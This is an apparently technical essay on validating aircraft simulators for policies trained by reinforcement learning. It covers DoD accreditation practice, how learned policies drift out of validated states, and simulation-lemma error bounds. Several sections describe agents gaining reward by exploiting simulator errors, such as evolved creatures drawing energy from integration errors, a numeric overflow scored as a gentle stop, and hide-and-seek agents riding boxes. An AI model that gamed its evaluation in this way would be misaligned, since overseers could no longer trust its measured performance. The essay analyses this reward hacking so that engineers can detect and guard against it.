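# Validating simulators in the states a learned control policy actually visits

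## What it means to validate a simulator for a given use

An aircraft simulator is a program that calculates how an aircraft will move from one moment to the next. To validate it, engineers compare its output with measurements from the real aircraft and judge whether the two agree closely enough for a stated use. Developers of military autonomy now train software to fly in these simulators, and the software can fly in ways that nobody anticipated when the comparison was made.

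In the autumn of 2025, an AI agent flying the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses as a testbed, turned left by banking right and pushing into negative g, so that the crew floated out of their seats. A pilot would ordinarily bank left and pull. James Wang, the flight test engineer who described the turn to Aerospace America, took part in Have Remy, a project in which the Air Force's test pilot school and Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade missiles. He and two other participants agreed that the agents had managed the move from simulation to the aircraft, and nothing in their account suggests that the simulator was wrong. But Lockheed Martin's own account, *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026), does not show what data, if any, had been used to check the simulator in that kind of flight. It mentions a high-fidelity F-16 simulator and over 100 live test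 points (planned conditions at which a crew tests the real aircraft) without giving any measured comparison of the simulator with the aircraft, at negative g or anywhere else.

After AI agents first flew the same aircraft in December 2022, the manager of that earlier programme reported "some differences compared to simulation-based results" and thought them normal for a move from virtual to live flight, according to DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency.

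Developers have little choice but to accept the risk. Learning agents need a great deal of experience, and real flight data is scarce, expensive and often classified, as *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) points out. Have Remy used billions of simulated missions, or roughly ten million for every live test point. Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn about the simulators, so most published measurements of this problem come from robotics and driving, with some from civil aviation.

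### States, actions and the policy that links them

An aircraft's *state* at each instant can be described by four numbers: its speed, angle of attack, sideslip and load factor. The angle of attack is the angle in the vertical plane at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and sideslip is the matching angle from the side. The load factor is the ratio of lift to weight, which the crew feel as g. It is 1 in steady level flight, perhaps 5 in a hard pull-up, and below zero when the pilot pushes the nose down hard enough to lift people off their seats. An *action* is the command at that instant, such as a stick position or a throttle setting.

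Real flight models are more detailed. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) gives researchers an F-16 model with 13 equations, and the software around it gives the agent a 16-element description of the aircraft. The F-16's designers gave up some natural stability for manoeuvrability, so a flight control computer has to keep the aircraft flyable, and a pilot's stick movement is in effect a command to that computer. A simulator therefore has to reproduce the computer's response as well as the airframe's.

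A *policy* is a rule, here a trained neural network, that turns a system's observations into commands. Those observations may not include the full state. In the last version of one experiment, Search gave the agent four time steps of readings from a distance sensor and none of the aircraft's own state. Such a policy flies the aircraft through angles of attack that it never measures, so it cannot directly detect when the angle is unusual.

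When the policy's commands change the state, and the new state determines its next commands, the two form a *closed loop*. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, who flight-tested a safety system on the X-62A, write this down in a way that makes the consequence easy to see. The aircraft by itself obeys

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the command. The function f describes how the state drifts without any command, and g describes what commands do to it. Now let a controller compute the command from the state, u = k(x). The equation becomes

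ẋ = f(x) + g(x)k(x),

and the command is no longer free. Given a starting state, and provided the functions are reasonably smooth, the equation fixes the whole path that follows. Swap k for another controller and the same aircraft, from the same start, passes through different states. A simulator contains approximations of f and g, good for some values of x and poor for others, and it is k that settles which values come up.

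A *rollout* is one run of a policy, step by step, from a starting state. A policy's *occupancy* is the share of time it spends in each combination of state and action over many rollouts. In an invented example, two policies each fly a hundred simulated left turns. One banks left and pulls, and spends nearly all its time at load factors between 2 and 5. The other banks right and pushes, and spends a third of its time at negative load factors. Both complete the turn in the same simulator, but a flight test that validates the simulator for one policy may provide almost no evidence of its accuracy for the other.

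### Verification, validation and accreditation

"Validated" has a narrower meaning in US defence policy than in ordinary speech. *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), the Department of Defense's department-wide instruction on simulations, distinguishes validation from verification and accreditation. In *verification*, engineers check a program against its own design. If the specification calls for a table of lift against angle of attack, they check that the program contains the table and reads the right row. A program can pass verification and still misrepresent the aircraft if the table's values are wrong. *Validation* is the process of determining how accurately the simulation represents the real world, "from the perspective of the specific intended use". *Accreditation* is official certification that the simulation is acceptable for a specific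 purpose.

Under the instruction, a statement of intended use names the class of problem (such as a decision to field a weapon), how the user will apply the simulation, and the kind of output it will supply. This detail matters because a simulator can be adequate for one use and not for another. A team might use an F-16 simulator to rank ten agents before flying the best of them, or to estimate how often the chosen agent will survive a missile. If the simulator overstates all ten agents' performance equally, the ranking will still be correct, but the survival estimate will be too high. According to the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025), a simulation accredited for one application in operational testing must be accredited again for each new one, though the earlier work may shorten the process.

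Validation also needs something to compare the simulation with, which the department calls the *referent*. Measurements from the live system are the best referent, but they may not exist, especially early in a programme. Other models or expert judgement can then be used instead. The guidebook includes a scale of authority from 1 to 9, on which expert judgement is 1, tests with real hardware or software in the loop are 6, and data from real operations are 9. A reader who is told that a simulator is valid therefore also needs to know for what use and against which referent. In what follows, *validation data* means only real measurements that the developers did not use to build the model.

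### Why validity belongs to a region

*Dynamics Modeling and Simulation of Large Transport Airplanes in Upset Conditions*, by Foster, Cunningham and colleagues at NASA and Boeing, shows how a simulator can be wrong outside the conditions in which it has been checked. The team compared the aerodynamic tables of an airliner simulation, representative of those federally certified for crew training, with new wind tunnel measurements at angles of attack up to 85 degrees. For pitching moment, which governs whether the nose tends to return after a disturbance, the simulation extrapolated between 20 and 30 degrees and held its last value beyond 30. This made the airliner far too stable in the extrapolated range and not stable enough above it. The simulation also kept the elevator's effectiveness constant above 20 degrees, where the measurements showed it was much lower.

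Manufacturers usually test up to and just past the stall at zero sideslip, and they test sideslip only up to the angle of attack at which the stall warning sounds. The simulator stores its data in a rectangular table of angle of attack against sideslip, so somebody has to fill in the untested combinations of high angle of attack and sideslip. The aircraft can reach these doubtful entries in normal handling. In the wind tunnel data, the stall began at an angle of attack near 12 degrees, while full nose-up elevator could hold the aircraft steady at about 25.

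The simulator is still suitable for its intended use. Crews can practise approaches and landings in it because those manoeuvres stay where the data is dense, but it would mislead an investigator who used it to reconstruct a loss-of-control accident. The evidence is limited because the referent was a scale model in a wind tunnel and the aircraft was an airliner. Fighters have had decades of research at high angles of attack, as Foster and colleagues note, so an F-16 simulator may well be much better there. Its accuracy will still vary from state to state, and someone has to find out where it is no longer good enough. Civil regulators use this idea too. The FAA's *FSTD Evaluation and Qualification for Upset Prevention and Recovery Training (UPRT) Tasks* (2018) maps a training simulator's "validation envelope" by angle of attack and sideslip, with less confidence the further a manoeuvre is from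 flight-test data.

Two axes are too few for a policy because the simulator's accuracy also depends on the actions. In the equations above, an error in g has no effect when u is zero and matters more as the command grows. At 22 degrees angle of attack, a simulator that overstates the elevator's power may predict the next instant well for a policy that leaves the stick alone and badly for one that pulls it. The *validated region* should therefore be defined as the set of states and actions in which validation data show the simulator to be accurate enough for its use. The region's size depends on the use, because different uses tolerate different amounts of error.

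### The usual validation campaign

In its guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends a nine-step procedure for establishing such a region. Planners write down the intended use, choose the outputs to compare and list the conditions, or factors, that they expect to influence those outputs. They decide how much disagreement they will accept and estimate how much data they need to detect more than that. They then repeatedly run the model, test the real system and correct the model until the simulator is good enough. After that, they verify the final version, compare it statistically with real data and judge whether it is acceptable for the intended use.

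For an aircraft evading missiles, the outputs might be peak load factor and miss distance, and the factors might be initial altitude, initial speed, and the range at which the missile is launched. The crew flies selected combinations of these factors, and engineers run the simulator from the same settings so that each live test point has a matching simulated one.

Live test points are expensive, so planners use statistical designs that require fewer of them. In the guidebook's worked example, a laser system that diverts heat-seeking missiles from helicopters, testing every combination of five factors would take 162 runs. A designed experiment needs about 34 for an 80 percent chance of detecting each factor's effect and each interaction between two factors, assuming effects twice as large as the random noise. This reduction depends on assuming that the response has a fairly simple shape. The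 experiment could miss a sharp change confined to a small range between the chosen settings, as can happen near a stall.

Comparing the simulator with the aircraft requires judgement. A statistical test can detect a difference too small to matter, and this becomes more likely as data accumulate. With only a handful of flights, it can easily miss a difference that does matter. The department therefore treats such tests as an aid to the decision. It also describes a fidelity score between 0 and 1, computed separately for each combination of inputs. One part of the score is exp(−z²/2), where z is the gap between the simulated and real averages divided by the spread of the real measurements, so a gap equal to the spread gives about 0.61. The other part lowers the score when the simulated and real results vary by different amounts.

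Analysts can then combine these local scores with the authority of the referent and the extent of the tested conditions into a single rating from 0 to 9. The rating is useful for comparing simulators, but it omits where the errors occur, which is what a policy's user most needs to know. Two simulators might both be rated 6 even though one has its errors at negative load factors and the other at high speed.

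People choose the conditions throughout. Under the guidebook, subject-matter experts first set a model's scope by identifying the inputs that should matter, then adjust it as results come in. Planners can also exclude conditions. If a system's concept of operations rules out flying fast at low altitude, for example, they can choose a design with no simulated test points there. This is sensible for a crew that follows the concept of operations, but a learned policy will fly fast and low whenever its training has favoured it, unless its designers have built the restriction into the reward or a separate limit on its commands.

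Another problem is that planners' factors mostly describe how a trial begins, but the simulator must also be accurate in the states the policy reaches later. In the 2022 flights, the test points varied the starting conditions and the simulated adversaries. In Have Remy, the crew picked a scenario and an agent on a tablet and pressed "go". From then until the missile hit or missed, or the aircraft exceeded its safety parameters, the agent's commands determined the angle of attack and the load factor. If the policy that later uses the simulator flies differently from the pilot or policy that flew the tests, a planner can match every starting condition between simulator and aircraft and still have no data from the states that follow.

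## How a learned policy leaves the validated states

A policy trained in simulation can leave the validated region for four reasons. Feedback enlarges small errors, training rewards the policy for exploiting the simulator's errors, good performance often lies near the aircraft's limits, and opponents force the policy into positions that nobody planned. They often act together, but each needs particular conditions, so developers can partly predict which will matter for a given system.

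### Feedback

Suppose a simulator is slightly wrong about how fast the nose rises when the stick comes back. After one command, the real aircraft's angle of attack differs a little from the simulated one. The policy observes the difference and gives a slightly different command, which changes the next state again. A simple model follows the gap δ between the real and simulated angles of attack:

δₜ₊₁ = aδₜ + e.

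Here e is the *one-step error*, the difference between the simulator's next state and the real one from the same state and action, and a is the factor by which the aircraft and the policy together multiply an existing gap in one step. At 50 steps a second, the same constant e of 0.01 degrees produces a gap after four seconds of about 0.5 degrees if a is 0.98, 2 degrees if a is 1, and 26 degrees if a is 1.02.

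Feedback is therefore most dangerous when the closed loop is unstable or nearly so. The F-16's flight control computer stabilizes an unstable airframe, but a policy that overcorrects can destabilize the aircraft again, just as a pilot can.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get for a policy that learns by copying an expert. Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in states that the expert visits. A mistake at step t can take it somewhere the expert never went, and there it may go wrong at every remaining step. Over a run of T steps, the expected number of bad steps is then at most about

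ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the run's length. (Ross and Bagnell state the bound as εT².) With one mistake in ten thousand steps and 50 steps a second, the ceiling is about 12 bad steps in a ten-second run and 50 in a twenty-second run.

The same reasoning applies to a policy trained in a simulator, with simulated flights in place of the expert's and the simulator's errors in place of the learner's mistakes. Quadratic growth is only the worst case. If the policy always returns to familiar states within k steps, each mistake leads to at most k bad steps, and the total number of bad steps grows in proportion to T. Long engagements and narrow training make quadratic growth more likely.

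A simulated dogfight can strongly amplify small differences, as Lockheed Martin's team found by accident with its agent for the AlphaDogfight Trials, a 2020 DARPA contest between AI agents flying simulated F-16s. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent, which came second. When the team ran it on a different design of graphics processor, identical networks with identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million. The agent acted 50 times per simulated second, and the differences sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss or a loss into a win. The team suspected hardware rounding and dealt with it by cutting the state values to six decimals and the commands to two.

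The flight model was the same on both machines, and two fights that diverge may both stay in ordinary states. But errors in aerodynamic tables are usually far larger than a millionth, and an agent in a real dogfight would encounter them at every step.

### Training as a search for errors

Feedback can carry a policy in any direction, but training has a preference. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm tries actions and makes those that earn more reward than expected more likely. It has only the simulator's reward to go on, which for a policy π is

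J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + b(π),

where J_real is what the policy would earn on the real system and b is the part due to the simulator's errors. Training looks for a large sum. It will find policies that are really good, policies with a large positive b, and mixtures of both.

The manoeuvre with the best simulated score will usually look better than it is, even if the simulator's errors are random and average out to zero. If a thousand manoeuvres are equally good in reality and their simulated scores are typically off by one point in either direction, the one with the best score will look about 3.2 points better than it is. With only ten manoeuvres, the overestimate would be about 1.5 points. Searching through more manoeuvres therefore makes the result more optimistic, even though the simulator is unchanged.

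In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues call this effect simulation optimization bias. They report that it is always optimistic, and that on average it shrinks as a policy trains on more versions of the simulator. Their result assumes that the real system comes from the same distribution as the simulated versions, so it doesn't cover flaws that all the versions share.

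The selection is strong when policies differ more in b than in real merit and have enough freedom to reach the flaw. In the air combat experiments in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, the agent chose only a heading and an airspeed, held each choice for about five seconds and stayed at constant altitude. Such an agent has few opportunities to exploit errors in the simulated aerodynamics beyond the stall, while an agent that moves the stick 50 times a second has many.

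*Simulator exploitation* occurs when a policy gains reward from an error in the simulator. Some of the oldest documented cases come from evolutionary computing, in which a program breeds designs or controllers over many generations and keeps the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects such cases from the researchers involved. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim in a simulator that used a simple method of calculating motion. The method was adequate at ordinary speeds but accumulated errors when things moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the resulting errors added energy that let them swim at impossible speeds.

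In another of their cases, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a controller for the brake that stops aircraft landing on a carrier, and it found nearly perfect solutions suspiciously fast. These solutions applied a force so large that it overflowed the computer's number format and registered as zero. The simulator scored this as a gentle stop, though a force that large would have destroyed a real aircraft.

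Muratore and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2020), who used reinforcement learning to train teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The agents could propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, and any box they held moved with them. The seekers learned to climb a ramp onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter.

Each of these simulators worked well enough in the situations its designers expected. The flaws mattered only at extreme speeds, at enormous forces or on top of a box, and the search reached those states because they led to high reward. We can't tell from these cases how often this happens, since people remember and retell the striking ones. None of the behaviours had to work on a real robot. For those that do, Koos and colleagues suggested in 2010 that the solutions that score best in simulation often depend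 on badly simulated phenomena. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that a policy can score very well just by exploiting modelling errors and corner cases.

### Favourable and unfavourable errors

Training steers a policy toward actions that the simulator makes look better than they are and away from those it makes look worse. Suppose a simulator overstates the turn rate of a hard pull by 3 degrees per second and understates that of a hard push by the same amount. The policy tries both early in training. Because the pull earns more reward than it should, the policy uses it more often and learns what to do in the states that follow it. The policy soon gives up the push, which earns less than it should.

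An engineer who tested both manoeuvres equally often would find an average error of zero. But the trained policy pulls nearly all the time, so the simulator overstates its performance by about 3 degrees per second. Training has shifted the policy towards the manoeuvre where the simulator's error is favourable.

When the policy pulls in the real aircraft, the aircraft turns more slowly than predicted, and engineers can see this error in the flight data. They cannot see the error in the push until someone tries a push. Meanwhile, that error leaves the policy without a manoeuvre it could have used, which could be the way out of a stall.

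A policy does not always learn to exploit a simulator error that would raise its reward. Training can reinforce the error only after the policy has encountered it, and a small flaw surrounded by low-reward states may go undiscovered. A reward designer who knows roughly where the flaw is can also remove the incentive to exploit it, for example by penalising high angles of attack.

### The edge of the flight envelope

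A policy can also end up in poorly tested states for the legitimate reason that they are the best places to be. In a level turn at load factor n and speed V, in feet per second, the rate of turn in radians per second is

ω = 32.2√(n² − 1)/V.

At 600 feet per second, an aircraft turns at about 15 degrees per second in a 5 g turn and about 21 in a 7 g turn. Pulling harder turns it faster until it reaches the limit of its structure, crew or wing. At low speed the limit is the wing, which produces the most lift just as it begins to stall.

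In the equation ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u from the previous section, the command u enters linearly, so the quickest way to reach a given state usually keeps the command at one end or the other of its permitted range. A policy trained to cruise economically rarely needs such extreme commands, but one trained to dodge a missile may use them much of the time.

Real data are scarce in these conditions because the conditions are dangerous or hard to hold steady, and effects that a modeller could safely ignore elsewhere become important. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot's battery. Its voltage drops under load, which reduces the torque the motors can deliver, and few simulators include this effect. The omission matters most when the robot is working at its limit and needs all its torque.

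A policy flying the F-16 may leave the validated states near or beyond the stall, depending on what the simulator's aerodynamic tables contain there. The AlphaDogfight agents flew in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator. The F-16 notes included with its JavaScript version, jsbsim.js, list wind tunnel data that NASA published in December 1979 as a source, but do not give the range of the tables. The NASA report, *Simulator study of stall/post-stall characteristics of a fighter airplane*, shows why that range matters in combat. Pilots flew typical low-speed combat manoeuvres in a simulator based on the wind tunnel data. With the basic control system, rapid, large rolls at low airspeed could make the aircraft pitch out of control. The pilots could also fly it into a deep stall that was difficult to leave.

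The airliner simulation in the previous section first extrapolated beyond the end of its data and then held its last value. According to JSBSim's *FGTable Class Reference* (2026), the current version of JSBSim returns the last value in the table and does not extrapolate. The program gets this value with nothing to mark it as a guess.

Holding the last value in a table beyond its end can make the simulated aircraft perform better or worse than the real one, depending on the quantity. If the real drag keeps rising beyond the table, the simulated aircraft has too little drag there, and training will tend to favour flying there. If the real control surfaces regain some power there, the simulated aircraft is less controllable than the real one, and the policy will tend to stay away.

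Staying inside the table is not enough to be safe, as one model of the VISTA shows. *Development of Non-Linear, Low-Speed Aerodynamic Model for the F-16/VISTA* (Kay, Ralston and Lash, 1997) describes a model, different from the one used in the trials, that runs without gaps from −80 to +90 degrees angle of attack and to 30 degrees of sideslip on either side. The model combines measurements from three wind tunnels because the main set of upright data covered only −5 to 60 degrees angle of attack and went only to 20 degrees of sideslip.

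They then compared the model with recorded flights at high angles of attack and found large differences within the range covered by its data table. Between about 22 and 50 degrees, the wind tunnel data overstated the normal force, which acts at right angles to the fuselage and provides most of the turning force in a hard turn. The normal force coefficient was too high by 0.2 to 0.3 in the stall region. For a 25,000-pound aircraft with the F-16's 300-square-foot wing, flying at 250 knots near sea level, an error of 0.25 is about 16,000 pounds of force, or about 0.6 g.

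An agent trained on the uncorrected data would have received too much reward for pulling hard into a stall. This is an inference from the direction of the error, and nobody has reported an agent exploiting it. On a standard F-16, the control computer limits the angle of attack to about 25 degrees, which would keep an agent out of most of the affected range as long as the limiter held.

The wind tunnel data also gave the aircraft a slight tendency to roll one way between 35 and 45 degrees, but in flight it rolled the other way, so Kay and colleagues had to mirror that part of the table. In part of this range, the real aircraft could hold a steady sideslip of more than 15 degrees to one side but no more than about 5 to the other. A policy trained on the original table could have learned that the wrong side was safe.

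After these corrections, the model matched the recorded flights well. The errors had been in the table from the start, but finding them required flight data from the same angles of attack. Kay and colleagues describe corrections only at positive angles, so these corrections don't provide a comparable check of the table at negative angles.

### Opponents and self-play

In air combat, the states a policy visits depend partly on the opponent, whose moves affect how hard the policy's aircraft must turn, how low it must fly and the angle at which the two aircraft meet. If the opponent is also learning, the typical fight keeps changing during training, and states that were rare early on may become routine later.

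Pope and colleagues trained their agent in this way, starting with easy scripted opponents. Once the agent was winning more often than losing, they added earlier versions of it and imitations of rival teams' agents, for thirty opponents in all besides self-play. They also gave it more fights against the difficult ones. Some opponents repeatedly drove agents below the contest's minimum altitude of 1,000 feet, which counted as a loss, and the team took this as a sign that it needed a component policy with better low-altitude tactics.

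The agent's behaviour also depended on its opponent. The agent consisted of three component policies and a selector that chose among them ten times a second. The selector used the policies in very different proportions against a copy of the agent than against an opponent that moved at random. The same trained agent can therefore have a different occupancy for each opponent, and validation data gathered against a predictable opponent may be of little use for judging the simulator's accuracy in a fight against a clever one.

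Training can reach unusual states even before the opponent does anything. For one of the component policies, half of the starting conditions were random, including the aircraft's attitude and its velocity along each body axis. Angle of attack and sideslip are calculated from those velocities, so the simulator could start an aircraft at angles it would rarely reach by flying. This is good for teaching recovery, but the policy also learns from whatever the tables hold at those angles.

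The resulting tactics surprised people mainly because they were so aggressive. If the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone ahead of the nose, the simulated gun always hit it, and did more damage at closer range. Two of the component policies were rewarded for pointing at the opponent from any direction, and learned to attack head-on. Using head-on attacks and shots from the side, Lockheed Martin's agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, by five fights to none. It had already lost the final to Heron Systems' agent, which kept attacking head-on at ranges below 800 feet, where Lockheed Martin's agent tended to break off.

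Pope and colleagues attribute that habit partly to how they trained the agent. They had given both aircraft ten times the normal health so that fights would last longer, and they suspect this taught the agent to give more weight to its next position than to immediate damage, which was sensible under the training rules.

None of this is simulator exploitation. The head-on attacks worked because of how the contest scored hits, and Pope and colleagues report no case of an agent profiting from an error in the flight model. They also do not report the angles of attack and sideslip that the agents reached, so readers cannot tell from their results whether the fights stayed within the range of the tables.

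If a simulator makes slow, high-angle flight look worse than it is, a policy flying alone will avoid it and so avoid the error. An opponent also weakens this protection, because an aircraft forced into slow flight is an easier target in simulation than in reality. Training then rewards the attacker for forcing the defender into the states that the defender is trying to avoid.

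## How local simulator errors add up to a wrong performance estimate

A simulator estimates the performance of a policy π as J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + b(π), where J_real(π) is the policy's real performance and b(π) is the simulator's error. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, breaks b(π) down into one-step errors. It explains how a simulator with a tiny average error on its validation data can still be badly wrong about a particular policy.

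### From one step to a whole flight

Let s be the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. Gusts and other disturbances make the next state uncertain, so the real system and the simulator each have a probability distribution over s′, written P_real and P_sim. The reward for one step, r(s,a), lies between 0 and 1 and is the same in both. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, reached when the reward is 1 at every step.

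The value V_real(s) is the total discounted reward that the policy can expect on the real system from state s, and V_sim(s) is the same in the simulator. J_real and J_sim are these values averaged over the starting states. Each value is the reward now plus the discounted value of what comes next:

V_real(s) = E[r(s,a) + γV_real(s′)], with s′ drawn from P_real,

V_sim(s) = E[r(s,a) + γV_sim(s′)], with s′ drawn from P_sim.

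Here E averages over the policy's actions and the next states. Subtracting the first line from the second removes the rewards and leaves a difference in which both the value function and the next state have changed. To separate the two changes, add and subtract the value V_sim at the real next state:

V_sim(s) − V_real(s) = γE[g(s,a)] + γE[V_sim(s′) − V_real(s′)], with s′ drawn from P_real,

where

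g(s,a) = E_sim[V_sim(s′)] − E_real[V_sim(s′)].

E_sim averages over the simulator's next states and E_real over the real ones. So g is the one-step error expressed in reward: how much better the simulated next state is than the real one, as valued by the simulator. The last term in the equation is the original gap one step later, so the same equation applies to it again. Each repetition adds another g, discounted once more, at a state that the real system has reached. The sum is

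J_sim(π) − J_real(π) = γ/(1 − γ) × average of g(s,a) over d_real,

where d_real is the policy's occupancy on the real system, with later steps discounted. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove this real-occupancy form for any two models. Exchanging the simulator and the real system therefore gives a simulated-occupancy form:

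J_sim(π) − J_real(π) = γ/(1 − γ) × average of h(s,a) over d_sim,

h(s,a) = E_sim[V_real(s′)] − E_real[V_real(s′)].

Both forms are exact, as an invented example shows. An aircraft earns a reward of 1 per step while flying and nothing after a crash. It never crashes in the simulator, but in reality it has a 2 percent chance of crashing at each step. With γ = 0.9, V_sim is 10 and V_real is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.98), or about 8.47, so the gap is 1.53. In the real-occupancy form, g is 10 − 9.8 = 0.2 while the aircraft flies, which it does for 0.8475 of its discounted time, so the gap is 9 × 0.8475 × 0.2 = 1.53. In the simulated-occupancy form, the aircraft flies all the time and h is 0.02 × 8.47 = 0.1695, so the gap is 9 × 0.1695 = 1.53.

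The occupancy and the value cannot both come from the simulator or both come from the real system. In this example, using the simulator for both gives 1.80, and using the real system for both gives 1.29.

If the simulator also assigns the wrong rewards to steps, for example because a simulated gun hits too often, those errors add to the gap.

### What an engineer needs to apply it

The real-occupancy form suits analyzing a flight test. Engineers set the simulator to a recorded state, apply the recorded command and note the simulated next state. They then run the policy in the simulator many times from both the simulated next state and the recorded one. The difference in average reward between the two sets of runs estimates g for that moment. Repeating this along the whole flight shows which moments contributed most to the gap.

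The result holds even if V_sim is badly wrong. If a flaw further along the path makes V_sim too high, that flaw's effect is added to the sum when the real aircraft reaches it. The method requires real flights by the policy being evaluated, and the recorded state must include everything that affects the next step, such as the flight control computer's internal memory.

Before the first flight, a developer has only the simulated occupancy, which is easy to obtain from rollouts. But h depends on V_real, which the flight is meant to measure, and on the real system's response in states it may never have visited. Researchers therefore replace h with an upper bound. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025), a medical application, uses the worst case over a set of functions assumed to contain V_real.

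In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) bound the error in a safety cost by multiplying the distance between simulated and real next states by the steepest rate at which the real cost can change. They acknowledge that estimating either factor takes real data, and they train with a substitute computed from simulations alone. The error was large enough in practice that, on a small race car and a four-legged robot, policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the safety limit in simulation but broke it in reality.

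### The same simulator, judged by two averages

A simpler limit uses the *total variation* between the real and simulated distributions, which is the share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states. It runs from 0 to 1. Since values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), neither g nor h can exceed the total variation times 1/(1 − γ), and so

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² × average total variation under the policy's occupancy.

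One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the number of steps at which an error can occur, and the other comes from how much future reward each error can affect.

Suppose a simulator has a total variation error of 0.001 in region A (say, ordinary flight) and 0.2 in region B (near the stall). The validation data come almost entirely from A, but the policy spends 40 percent of its time in B. With γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 90.

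| | Time in A | Time in B | Average one-step error | Bound on the gap, on a scale of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data | 99% | 1% | 0.003 | 0.27 |
| Policy | 60% | 40% | 0.081 | 7.25 |

The same simulator has an average error 27 times larger under the policy than on the data. A team that relied on the validation average would conclude that simulated scores were accurate to within 0.27, which would be true for a policy that flew the way the data were collected. For this policy, the simulated score could be off by most of the scale. Nearly all of the bound comes from the error in B. Halving that error would lower the bound by 3.6, compared with 0.03 for halving the error in A.

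Published versions of the bound have different constants, partly because they use different conventions. Some measure error by the sum of absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) uses an occupancy that sums to 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1, so its bound shows one fewer factor of 1/(1 − γ).

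### How loose the bound is

The 7.25 is an upper bound, and the real gap is probably much smaller. The gap would reach 7.25 only if every simulator error replaced the worst possible next state with the best possible one. If the wrong next states differ from the right ones by at most 0.5 in value instead of 10, the bound drops to 9 × 0.081 × 0.5, or about 0.36.

The bound also loosens quickly as the horizon grows. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 9,900 and the scale runs to 100. The validation average gives a bound of 30, but the policy's average gives about 800, which is useless because it exceeds the whole scale. At 50 steps a second, a discount of 0.99 gives a horizon of only about two seconds.

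In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) traced part of this looseness to the usual proof. The classic lemma assumes that the total variation is at most ε in every state, and gives a bound of γε/(1 − γ)². For ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 18, although the largest possible error is 10. The proof counts another 20 percent of the total probability as misplaced at every step, even though much of it is already misplaced after several steps, so in the aircraft example it counts some aircraft as crashing more than once.

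Lobel and Parr instead tracked the overlap, the share of probability on which simulator and reality still agree. After t steps it is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. With correct rewards, this leads to

|V_sim(s) − V_real(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which comes to 6.43 in the same case. Nobody can improve on this formula knowing only ε and γ, because the crashing aircraft reaches it exactly. For small errors the old and new bounds nearly agree: at ε = 0.001 they are 0.090 and 0.089.

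No error in the two-region example exceeds 0.2, so Lobel and Parr's formula limits the gap to 6.43, slightly better than the average-based bound of 7.25. For a policy that spends 99 percent of its time in A, the average-based bound is 0.27, which is far better. An analyst can calculate both bounds and keep the smaller. However, Lobel and Parr's formula does not guarantee a valid bound if an average error is used. The crashing aircraft has an average error of 0.017 under its real occupancy, for which the formula gives 1.32, less than the true gap of 1.53.

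Dann and colleagues cite Lobel and Parr as showing that such bounds are already structurally tight. This is true of the bound that averages error over real occupancy, and the crashing aircraft example also reaches that bound exactly. But Lobel and Parr found the classic bound, which uses one ε for all states, very loose when γ is close to 1.

Total variation has another weakness for aircraft. If the simulator and the real system are both free of randomness, any difference between their next states, even a thousandth of a degree in angle of attack, counts as a total variation of 1. Luo and colleagues give a bound that uses distance instead:

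|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × L × average distance between simulated and real next states,

where the average is over the real occupancy and L is the most that V_sim can change per unit of distance. If one degree of angle of attack changes the value by at most 0.5, and the simulator is off by 0.01 degrees per step, the bound is 9 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.045. Luo and colleagues call the assumption of a limited L a strong one. It would fail at the 1,000-foot floor in the AlphaDogfight Trials, where being one foot lower lost the fight.

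### Errors that cancel and errors that do not matter

The bounds ignore the sign of each error, but in the exact forms, errors of opposite sign cancel. The previous section's overrated pull and underrated push could offset each other for a policy that used both equally, but training favours the pull.

An error also has no effect on the performance estimate if the wrong next state has the same value as the right one. If a simulator shifts both aircraft in a dogfight over open sea 50 metres east, the fight is unchanged even though every position is wrong. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that omits the static predicts the scene poorly but still estimates every policy's value correctly.

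*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they lead to the same updates when an algorithm calculates values from them. The restriction to a given set matters for validation because a simulator without sun glare may be adequate for a policy that steers by radar but wrong for one that uses a camera.

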